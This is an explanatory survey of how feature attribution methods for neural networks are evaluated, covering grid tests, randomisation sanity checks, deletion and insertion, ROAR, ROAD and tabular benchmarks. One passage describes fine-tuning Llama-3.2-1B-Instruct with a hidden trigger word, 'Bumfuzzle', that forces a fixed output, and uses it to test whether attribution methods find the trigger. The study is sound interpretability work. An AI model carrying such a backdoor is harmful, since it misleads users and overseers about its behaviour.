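Rao and colleagues' stricter setting, DiFull, passes each photograph in a two-by-two grid through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier. The other three photographs cannot influence that classifier, so any attribution to them is an error. Two opposite corners show the same class, which reveals whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class or only what the classifier used.

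Grad-CAM highlights both corners because it averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a map has two cells, both with an activation of 1, and the output depends only on the left one. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by this average and gives each cell 0.5, so half the credit goes to a cell that has no effect. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging step, avoids the error.

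The gradient-based methods and occlusion did very well in this setting, but they could hardly have failed, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero and covering the pixel does not change the output. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot measure whether the credit within the correct photograph is in the right place. Random scores confined to that photograph would also get a perfect result.

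### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the final step from feature maps to classes, and Integrated Gradients to the pixels, where it has to explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier. They tested each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18.

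On the ordinary grid, gradient-based methods applied at the input placed credit outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did very badly when applied at the input. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer where it was applied rather than from its formula.

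This result comes from the ordinary grid, where the correct answer is less certain. On DiFull, a gap remains even at the last layer, because Grad-CAM, unlike the gradient-based methods, still assigns attribution to the disconnected photograph.

Smoothing the maps also closes the gap on the ordinary grid. Rao and colleagues smoothed the scores of Integrated Gradients at the input of VGG11, using a window 257 pixels wide on grids 448 pixels wide, and the method then overtook Grad-CAM at the last layer. Smoothing helped gradient times input on VGG11 too, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the signals between layers. A ranking of these methods on one network could therefore mislead someone who uses another.

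Comparing methods at the same layer is the right way to learn whether one formula is better than another. But a coarse map from the last layer cannot show which individual pixels mattered, however well it scores on a grid of four photographs.

### Scrambling weights and labels

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two checks on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

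In its weight check, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compares each new map with the original. It also randomises single layers on their own. The label check trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. Its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The weight check uses Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and both checks use smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

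The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the originals after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

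A four-pixel image with values (0, 0, 3, 3) shows how this can happen. If the slopes before randomisation are (0.5, −1, 2, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 6, −3). If random weights produce the slopes (1, 2, −1, 2), it gives (0, 0, −3, 6). The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with the signs and 0.78 when the signs are ignored. The two zero pixels score zero under any weights, so the map still shows the outline of the image.

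It is hard to call the similarity a fault, because with zero as the reference input those pixels contribute nothing in either network. But Adebayo and colleagues point out that the map can mislead, since a person who sees a recognisable object in it may assume that the network has learned something.

### Objections to the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. The only object in an ordinary image of a handwritten digit is the digit. A good explanation of a trained network highlights it, and a good explanation of an untrained network may too. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the attribution method has not failed.

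Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network has to identify the digit and another the shape. In another, two photographs appear side by side and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these tasks, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate methods, since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass. However, they judged example maps by eye, and the original checks were meant to replace that kind of judgement.

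Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change in the weight check. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks to compare this check with a test that replaces the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies. The two tests produced conflicting rankings. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the weight check but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test.

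One cause is noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The check reads this as a large change and awards a nearly perfect score. Random scores, an uninformed baseline, can thus beat a faithful method. The plain gradient of a deep ReLU network is itself noisy, which helps it here.

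The other cause is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful method has to score the patch zero both before and after. Strong signals also tend to remain dominant. Binder and colleagues prove a result about a neuron with random weights and two equal-sized groups of inputs. If every signal in one group is at least ten times every signal in the other, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of contributing more. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should change little.

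Five of the six authors helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the weight check, and they concede that the blurring test is imperfect too. But the argument about noise does not depend on that test. They advise using the check only to establish whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This sensible limit leaves the original case against guided backpropagation unsettled, since a faithful map should also keep some of its structure.

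Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT averages the explanations over many slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between maps with a check on whether the explanation becomes more complex, as measured by its entropy, after the whole network is randomised. Pure noise should no longer pass, because randomisation doesn't make it more complex. Both versions still test only whether an explanation depends on the weights, so a method could pass and still credit the wrong features.

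### From built models to trained ones

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, on the data from their units. This directly tests whether results from hand-built networks carry over to trained ones.

| Unit | Method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
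| Interaction | Shapley value, by sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Conflict | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Conflict | Shapley value, by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

In both units, the clear difference between the methods nearly disappeared with trained networks. Trained networks make prediction errors, so the expected scores fit them only approximately, which may explain part of the change. How a network computes its function also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a conflict over many neurons, so fewer of the slopes become zero at the same time. For the interaction unit, the switch is always 0 or 1 in the data, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at values in between, where a hand-built and a trained network can behave quite differently.

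Yang and Kim defend simple benchmarks by arguing that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The conflict unit is a counterexample, because Integrated Gradients did worse on the simple hand-built network than on the trained one. Failing a simple test may therefore predict how a method does on harder tests no better than passing it does.

With larger models, it is again unclear what the model uses. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on shapes over textured backgrounds that carried no information about the class. Three gradient-based methods assigned 94% to 96% of their credit to the shape or the area just around it in a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% in a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the image. The methods may be less accurate on transformers, or the transformer may have used the background.

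Their largest test uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to answer with one Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", then compared the credit each method gave that word with the positive credit it gave the rest of the prompt. They made two versions, both of which responded to the word every time. One had lost most of its general ability, solving 8.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the original model. On this version, occlusion scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The other version still solved 50.8% of the problems, and on it the same methods scored 0.078, 0.057 and −0.006. The methods ranked in the same order, but even the best one gave the trigger word little credit relative to the rest of the prompt. Fine-tuning made the model respond to the trigger but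 did not control which other words could influence that response, so these low scores may be errors or may correctly show the influence of the rest of the prompt.

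## Removing features from real inputs, with and without retraining

When a network is trained on real data, such as photographs or bank records, and the correct attributions are unknown, most comparisons rely on removing features and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

### Deletion, insertion and the order of removal

To calculate a deletion score, researchers rank the features of one input by their attributions. They replace the top feature with a supposedly uninformative value, such as zero, and record the model's output for the predicted class. They repeat this down the ranking, leaving earlier replacements in place, until every feature has been replaced. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs. A small area is good because it means the output fell early. Many papers call this procedure pixel flipping.

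The researcher can also remove the lowest-ranked features first. Losing unimportant features should hardly affect the output, so a large area is good here. To compute the insertion score, the researcher starts with every feature set to its replacement value and restores features from the top of the ranking. A large area is good here too.

The loan applicant from the start of the report, with salary 1, savings 3 and credit history 2, shows how the scores work. Integrated Gradients ranks salary first, credit history second and savings last. The Shapley value puts credit history first, with salary and savings tied behind it. With zero as the replacement value, the outputs are:

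| Columns removed | Integrated Gradients, highest first | Shapley value, highest first | Integrated Gradients, lowest first | Shapley value, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area (average height of the curve) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Integrated Gradients scores better than the Shapley value on deletion, but worse when the lowest-ranked features are removed first. Insertion gives exactly the same areas under the curve as lowest-first removal, because restoring features starting with the highest-ranked produces the same inputs in reverse order.

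The two removal orders give different results because of savings. Integrated Gradients assigns savings zero attribution, so lowest-first removal removes savings first, which lowers the applicant's score by a full point. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) treats highest-first removal as a test of the top of an attribution map and lowest-first removal as a test of the bottom.

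Summarizing the curve by its area can also hide its shape. In a comparison from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to fool a network. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

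### Lost information or a strange input

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph with thousands of pixels replaced by grey is out of distribution, so the model's score for the class may fall even if the remaining pixels contain enough evidence for it.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was 76.68% accurate on intact images and 0.5% accurate on the damaged ones. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, but the original network could not use it.

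Strangeness can affect the ranking of attribution methods because it may not reduce the output equally for all of them. Some methods select scattered pixels and others compact regions, and removing these damages an image in different ways. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to a pixel-flipping comparison and concluded that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall in output.

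The effect also depends on the model. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares two ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. One lost confidence quickly as patches of the image were replaced with the average colour. The other had learned to ignore blank patches from training on many altered images, so it stayed confident in the correct class even after much of the image was removed. A person could not have predicted this difference by looking at the damaged images.

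Other replacement values remove too little information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less from the model than using one colour for all segments. The problem grew with the number of segments, because small segments are often nearly uniform in colour already.

### How the replacement value can decide the ranking

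Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, calculated deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated the test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, including noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

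Their explanation starts with a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ at that step and at every later one. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th feature removed and the score is the sum of the outputs after each of the $d$ removals, then

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}\,(x_{u_k}-r_{u_k})$$

The multiplier $d-k+1$ is largest for the earliest removals, so removing the features with the largest $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ first gives the lowest, and therefore best, score.

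Picard and colleagues state two propositions about this model. When the test replaces features with zero, the best ranking is by $w_ix_i$, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal. RISE averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the paper states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, because both rank features by $w_i$.

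The zero-replacement result is correct, but the noise result is backwards. The proof for zero replacement drops a minus sign and then applies the ordering rule the wrong way round, and these two mistakes cancel. The proof for noise makes only the ordering mistake. Noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the lowest score comes from altering the features with the lowest weights first. The function $2a+3b$ at (4, 1), where the output is 11, shows the difference:

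| Alteration | Expected outputs, $a$ first | Sum | Expected outputs, $b$ first | Sum | Method with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 3, 0 | 3 | 8, 0 | 8 | Gradient times input |
| Add the noise | 12, 13.5 | 25.5 | 12.5, 13.5 | 26 | Gradient times input |
| Subtract the noise | 10, 8.5 | 18.5 | 9.5, 8.5 | 18 | Plain gradient |

The plain gradient ranks $b$ first, which is the better order only when the test subtracts the noise. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie in expectation. The paper extends both propositions to insertion, where the noise result is also backwards.

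Even with the correction, the best ranking on a linear model depends on $r_i$, so choosing a replacement value amounts to choosing the winning method's reference input. A test that replaces removed features with the mean favours Integrated Gradients with the mean as its reference over the same method with a reference of zero. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on neural networks.

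### Why insertion looks stable

Insertion rankings changed much less in the ResNet-50 experiments, which covered 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the images were still close to the training data.

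Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues suggest that it therefore gives higher scores to methods that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. The same warning applies to lowest-first removal, which passes through the same images. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which compared methods for networks that outline objects, found that insertion may also give higher scores to broad maps. The paper does not rank methods by insertion alone.

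Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. The ones that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Even when the replacement filled the whole image, the network often predicted some class with confidence.

One proposal is to make a replacement image for each network. An optimisation process adjusts the image until the activations in the network's penultimate layer are as close to zero as possible, so the class scores depend almost entirely on the final layer's constant terms. To keep the image fairly natural, the process holds its mix of coarse and fine detail at the dataset average.

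This replacement achieved a better balance between removing information and staying in distribution, partly because it is constructed to have near-zero activations, which give low class scores and limit the distance to the nearest training image. However, the test pastes pieces of the replacement into a photograph, where they may not be neutral. Picard and colleagues also do not show that the rankings become more accurate, which would require a known correct ranking.

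#### Filling gaps with a generative model

A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, can fill the gaps with plausible content. Blücher and colleagues found that this kept the network's predictions more reliable than the other replacements they tested. They measured reliability by the average area under the curve when features are removed in random order. A high value means the network still recognises the original class after much of the image has been removed.

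Picard and colleagues object to generated replacements. Suppose a network identifies huskies by the snow behind them. A good explanation highlights the snow, so deletion removes it first, but the diffusion model uses the remaining snow to fill the gap with more. The network's output stays high, and the good explanation gets a poor score. Blücher and colleagues' measure would count that high output as reliability, although the removal has failed. Picard and colleagues' measure of removed information also tracks how much of the original prediction survives, but they treat survival as bad.

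### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues address the distribution problem by training a new network on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network and calculate attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
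4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 versions of the attribution methods and repeated each training run five times. As uninformed baselines, they included a random ranking and the Sobel edge filter.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level of removal. Even with 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three were only about 4 to 5 percentage points apart. With SmoothGrad applied, they still did no better than random. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

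The three basic methods did worse than random partly because of how the test treated signs. Squaring their scores, which makes them all positive, put the methods slightly ahead of random. The headline result therefore applies to the signed scores, and ranking pixels by the size of their attributions would lead to a less damning conclusion.

#### What retraining changes

Retraining produces a different network from the one that the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features, because it measures a series of new models.

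The distinction matters when features are redundant. The bank model discussed earlier uses salary in euros and ignores the same salary in dollars, so a faithful explanation ranks the euro column higher. But if the test removes that column and retrains the model, the retrained model can use dollars with no loss of accuracy, and the faithful explanation gets no credit for its ranking. Such redundancy is one reason Katakam's five methods nearly tied under ROAR on two tabular datasets.

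Images have even more redundancy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained networks' accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation. With other methods, accuracy fell sooner. The result doesn't show whether the first 70% were unimportant to the original network or whether the retrained networks found substitutes.

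Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the test began removing the informative features.

This supports ROAR as a test of which features carry information, but it is a poor argument that retraining improves a test of faithfulness. All 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones, called suppressor variables, to cancel it. Removing them without retraining lowers accuracy because the original model relies on them. Retraining hides this reliance by letting a new model cancel the noise in another way.

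Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, or 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required.

### The shape of the missing area

A retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed how serious this can be, using a task in which the network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. This leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can infer the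 answer from the hole's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

Rong and colleagues write the information left in the altered image as

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ is the class and $M$ is the mask, which marks the removed pixels. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The test should measure $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the information in the image beyond what the mask gives away. The term $I(C;M)$ is the leak. If the replaced pixels are easy to spot, the altered image already reveals the mask, so $I(C;M\mid x')$ is zero and nothing offsets the leak.

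To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask leaks nothing about the class, so the leak may also help explain why Hooker and colleagues found that ordinary methods did worse than random.

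#### ROAD: making the holes harder to see

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. For example, if the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5 before the noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. The filled-in pixels were much harder for a trained network to detect than pixels replaced with a fixed colour.

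Rong and colleagues tested ROAD on eight methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and three averaged versions of each. They measured how closely the rankings agreed under different versions of the test:

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
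| Highest first and lowest first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the gaps left by removed features were less visible. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The new filling also changed the ranking of the four versions of Integrated Gradients in the retrained highest-first test. The SmoothGrad version came last with a fixed colour and first with neighbour averages. A published ROAR ranking may therefore depend as much on the grey pixels used as filling as on the attribution methods.

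Greater agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, since tests with a common bias will also agree. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues tested a wider range of models and datasets and found that ROAD was no more consistent than simpler tests. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD is also unsuitable for tables and text, because its averages rely on neighbouring pixels being similar.

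#### Blurring a map can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another effect of shape. They smoothed finished attribution maps with one of two simple filters, without using the network or the image. They compared average accuracy before and after smoothing across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels, giving 81 comparisons per filter. Under ROAR, smoothing improved the score in 74 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. Under ROAD, the figures were 76 and 78.

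Smoothing a map in this way cannot add information about the network, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not by itself show that a map contains more of that information. But a smoothed map may be a better guide to the important regions, just as an average of noisy measurements can be more useful than the separate readings. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that ROAR scores smoothed maps too highly.

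Their experiment with random masks is more persuasive because neither kind of mask contains information about the network. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, they removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same area. With half the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

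A method that highlights compact regions can therefore score better than random pixels without finding anything the network uses. This may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues say appear to remove whole objects. A random rectangle would have been much harder for these two methods to beat than scattered random pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score.

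### Training once on random gaps

Later tests train the network to handle missing features, but remove those features at random so that the gaps contain no information about the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) divides each image into patches, 16 in the main version, and trains the network on a mixture of intact images and images with one patch missing. At test time it removes each patch in turn and checks whether removing the patches with the highest attributions causes the largest drops in output. The altered test images are like those the network was trained on, and the same trained network can be used to test every attribution method.

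The test removes only one patch at a time, so it misses redundant evidence, as occlusion does. Occluding the same patches with the same replacement value would match the answer key by construction.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) allows larger gaps. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with random pixels missing, up to a fixed limit. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, up to the same limit. For example, if the limit is 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, a test of the top 400 pixels removes at most 100 of them at a time. The removed pixels can still cluster on one object, which rarely happens in the fine-tuning images, so the altered images may not be fully familiar to the network.

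To check their test, Zheng and colleagues made increasingly bad versions of an attribution map by adding noise. The correct order runs from the least noisy version to the noisiest. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the one each test produced for ResNet networks when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. The signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse.

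| Dataset | Original map | Plain removal | ROAR | Limited random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with noisier maps scoring better. A more likely cause than smoothness is that the mask's outline reveals the class, and adding noise to a map blurs that outline. Smoothness cannot explain the result because it would have favoured the cleaner maps.

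Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. In the other three rows, removing a limited random share of the top pixels was enough. All four tests recovered the correct order in all of these settings when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first.

Recognising added noise is easier than comparing two methods. All the maps in each row come from the same method, so they share its resolution and its treatment of signs. The results show that F-Fidelity can detect a damaged explanation, but not that it would correctly rank Grad-CAM against Integrated Gradients.

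For generated text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also controls how much information a removal test takes away, so that the test does not penalise methods merely for spreading their scores differently.

### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues kept the original network and changed the score instead. They tested six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet images. They combined five ways of filling gaps, four patch counts and two networks to create 40 versions of the removal test. These versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the highest-ranked patches were removed first, and 23 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. They note that someone could promote a favoured method by picking the version in which it does best.

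Part of the disagreement comes from how much room each test leaves for improvement. Suppose the model's output is a probability, and removing features in random order gives an area of 0.9. With lowest-first removal, even a perfect method can raise this by only 0.1, while highest-first removal leaves 0.9 to gain. If random removal gives 0.1, the situation is reversed. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two areas into the symmetric relevance gain:

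$$\mathrm{SRG} = \text{area with lowest first} - \text{area with highest first}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever the replacement value. For the loan applicant, the Shapley value scores 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07, and Integrated Gradients scores 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. Integrated Gradients succeeded in the deletion test but not here, because removing its lowest-ranked column has as large an effect as removing its highest-ranked one.

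With this score, the 40 versions of the test gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. In another comparison, on one ResNet-50, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they replaced removed features in the same way as the test and 0.40 when they used the mean instead. They ranked first either way, as LRP scored 0.35, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05.

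Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on 12 attribution methods with 10 replacement values and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' result to using replacements that remove more information. But the studies also recorded different outputs, with Blücher and colleagues using class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and Picard and colleagues using the unbounded scores from which the network calculates those probabilities. A few images with very large scores can dominate an average of unbounded scores, so the retest does not isolate the effect of the replacement value.

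Papers from 2026 still rely on deletion and insertion, but some vary the replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. Averaging makes it harder to manipulate results by choosing a favourable replacement, though it can hide that a method outperforms others with black but does worse than them with blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates methods with two kinds of alteration and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, much like the symmetric relevance gain. It also proposes a method that directly optimises these areas, so that method's high score shows that the optimisation worked, and a different kind of test is needed to show whether its explanations are better.

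## Comparisons on tabular data across linear, tree and neural models

Image classifiers are mostly neural networks, but people analyse tables with anything from logistic regression to tree ensembles. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion need only a model's outputs, so they run on all of these models. Tables are therefore the most direct way to test whether a ranking of attribution methods on a linear model holds on a nonlinear one. Few benchmarks test this, and the largest one discussed here has no published results for linear models.

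### Coefficients as ground truth

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods and random scores on eight datasets. One is synthetic, and the other seven cover lending, income, criminal justice and health, with 768 to 102,209 rows and 7 to 23 features. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

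For the logistic regressions, the model's coefficients served as ground truth. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the coefficients on four of the datasets.

| Method | Home-equity loans | Adult Income | Pima diabetes | Framingham heart study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
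| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 | −0.047 | 0.208 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.215 | −0.047 | 0.280 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.076 | −0.013 |

The perfect scores follow from the formula for logistic regression. The model's probability and its slopes are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

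The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the slopes rank the features as the coefficients do. SmoothGrad averages such slopes, which keeps the order.

Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without the step that multiplies the average slope by the feature's distance from the reference input. With that step and a reference of zero, the method would have ranked the features by $w_ix_i$ and scored exactly the same as gradient times input. Their version of LIME also estimates slopes, because it adds a little Gaussian noise to the row and fits a line to the outputs, whereas another version switches features on and off.

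Suppose a logistic regression for loan approval uses salary and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1, with coefficients of 2 and 3. For an applicant with a salary of 0.9 and savings of 0.1, salary contributes 1.8 to the weighted sum and savings 0.3, so gradient times input ranks salary first. The coefficients give the opposite order, so the rank correlation is −1. The benchmark therefore counts the contributions as wrong, even though someone who asks why this applicant got the loan needs them.

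Agarwal and colleagues see such results as a way to identify the limitations of existing methods. The low scores show that SHAP and gradient times input recover coefficients poorly, but neither method is meant to recover them.

The answer key also has no equivalent for a neural network, whose slopes can change from one row to the next. Two methods that both score 1.000 on every logistic regression can therefore disagree on a network, as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients do on $\min(a+b,1)$ at (1, 1).

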